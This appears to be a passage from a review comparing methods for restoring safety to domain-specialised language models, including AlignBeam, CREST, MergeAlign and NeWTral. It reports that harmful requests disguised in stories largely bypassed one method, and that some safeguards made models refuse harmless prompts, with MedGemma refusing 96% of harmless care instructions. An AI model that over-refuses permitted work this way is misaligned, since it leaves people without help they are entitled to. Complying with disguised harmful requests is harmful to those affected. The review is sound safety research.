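*ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) combines an aligned model's predictions with the specialist's for the first few tokens, since an answer that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. Models from different families split text into tokens differently, so the method converts the aligned model's 50 most likely tokens into text and then into the specialist's tokens. If the aligned model gives "Sorry" a 60% probability and the specialist gives it 2%, an equal mix gives it 31% before rescaling. After six tokens, or 20 for a math model, the specialist continues alone. By default,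 the method generates three answers this way, and a judge model picks the safest.

With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the guide, refusals of plainly harmful requests rose from 40% to 92% in a medical model and from 30% to 95% in a financial one. When harmful requests were disguised in longer stories, refusals rose only from 14% to 16% in the medical model and fell from 43% to 33% in the financial one.

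Chawla and colleagues report that accuracy fell by only 0.4 points in both math and medicine. The math result, a drop from 77.0% to 76.6%, is reassuring. In medicine, the model scored 13.1% before the intervention, less than guessing should give on a multiple-choice exam, so the test can't show whether its medical skill survived. The team also measured accuracy with one candidate answer but safety with three.

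The guide's tendency to refuse also carried over. A general Llama model's refusal rate rose from 11% to 22% on OR-Bench's hard set of harmless prompts. Its refusal rate on XSTest rose from 6% to 40%, but the team included that benchmark's harmful questions, so many of those refusals may have been correct.

Gan and colleagues argue against mixing token predictions throughout an answer, because the guide may not detect when a specialist has finished. They tested an earlier method of this kind on a math model. With one guide, Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 79% to 28%, and 85% of the wrong outputs contained the right answer. In those outputs, the model had solved the problem but kept writing, so the scoring program picked up a later number. Three other guides lowered accuracy by only about three points. Mixing only the opening tokens, as Chawla and colleagues do, seems to avoid most of this problem.

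CREST, the alternative from Gan and colleagues, changes the specialist's internal states instead. A one-time setup uses 100 prompts to learn how the specialist's states correspond to the aligned model's. For each request, the specialist writes up to 15 tokens, and CREST checks whether its internal state resembles those that led to unsafe answers. If so, CREST calculates a safer direction from the aligned model, converts it to match the specialist's states and adds it to them for the next 50 tokens.

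CREST reduced the share of insecure programs written by a coding model from 18% to 14%, or about 14 fewer out of 351, which could be chance. A math model's accuracy on XSTest rose from 92% to 96%. The medical model was already refusing 99% of unsafe questions, so it had almost no room to improve.

Scores changed by at most one point in each of the three fields, but the coding result is doubtful. The unsteered Qwen2.5-Coder solved only 23% of the HumanEval problems in this setup, while Sivapiran and Uddin measured 81% for the same model on the stricter HumanEval+. The test probably missed most of the model's coding skill, with or without CREST.

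### Which method costs least?

The studies used different models and tests, so the table gives each method's own before-and-after results and isn't a ranking.

| Method | Safety regained | Skill kept | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO on all weights, medicine | Safe answers on BeaverTails, 68% → 90% | Medical average, 61.4 → 58.6 | Preference data and training |
| MergeAlign, medicine | Safe answers on BeaverTails, 68% → 99.7% | Medical average, 61.4 → 61.3 | The base model and an aligned model trained from it |
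| NeWTral | Harmful requests answered, 70% → 13% | 3.7 points fewer correct answers | A translator trained for that base model |
| SPECTRA, early version, medicine | Successful automated attacks, 31% → 4% | Reported as preserved by the full method | The original aligned model, harmful and harmless prompts |
| AlignBeam | Plainly harmful requests refused, 38% → 92% | 0.4 points lower in math, unclear in medicine | A small aligned model from any family, 2 to 5 times the computing time |
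| CREST, code | Insecure programs, 18% → 14% | Little measured change, but a doubtful test | An aligned model from any family, 100 prompts, 1.3 times the computing time |

Merging is the best-supported method when a suitable aligned model exists, as one does for most open model families. It adds no overhead when the model is running, and tests have measured both the safety gained and the skill lost. NeWTral is convenient for a downloaded adapter only if someone has already trained a translator for the adapter's base model. The two guiding methods work across model families, but neither has a convincing test of medical skill in a model that needed repair.

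### When re-alignment is avoidable

A developer who still has the specialist data can include safety examples in the domain training from the start. In the NeWTral experiments, models trained this way answered 1% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after NeWTral's repair, and lost slightly fewer correct answers. In a separate comparison, models trained with a safety penalty during domain training answered 6% of harmful requests, and their answers stayed slightly closer to the specialist's. Both approaches need the specialist and safety data at the same time, so they can't help someone who has only the finished adapter.

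Penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point doesn't make it safe if the starting point was never aligned. In one experiment, adapters trained with this penalty still answered 71% of harmful requests because the base model had never been aligned. The penalty might work better for a model that starts out safe, but the experiment didn't test one.

Some domain models may not need repair. MedGemma 1.5 already refused nearly all unsafe patient questions, and another round of safety tuning could only have made it more cautious. Developers should therefore test a domain model with both harmful requests and harmless ones from its field before trying to fix it.

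Adding a safety reminder to the prompt takes less work than any of these methods, but it improves safety only slightly. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* tested this on the 17 models that most often obeyed harmful instructions. Their average rate of unethical responses fell only from 90% to 85%. In the smaller MedGemma, the reminder raised refusals of harmless instructions from 7% to 96%, which made the model useless as a care assistant.

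An external safeguard can't reduce a model's skill, but it can prevent users from benefiting from it. When Chawla and colleagues put the safety classifier Llama Guard in front of a general Llama model, the system refused 99% of plainly harmful requests. It also refused about 35% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set, compared with 11% without the filter and 22% with AlignBeam.

Developers can also use a general assistant instead of specializing a model and then making it safe again. In the MergeAlign study, Meta's aligned Llama 3 was already safe and scored only 3.3 points below the specialist model in medicine and 3.6 points below the one in finance. Specialization helped much more on some tasks, such as answering questions about company reports, where the finance model led by 12.6 points.
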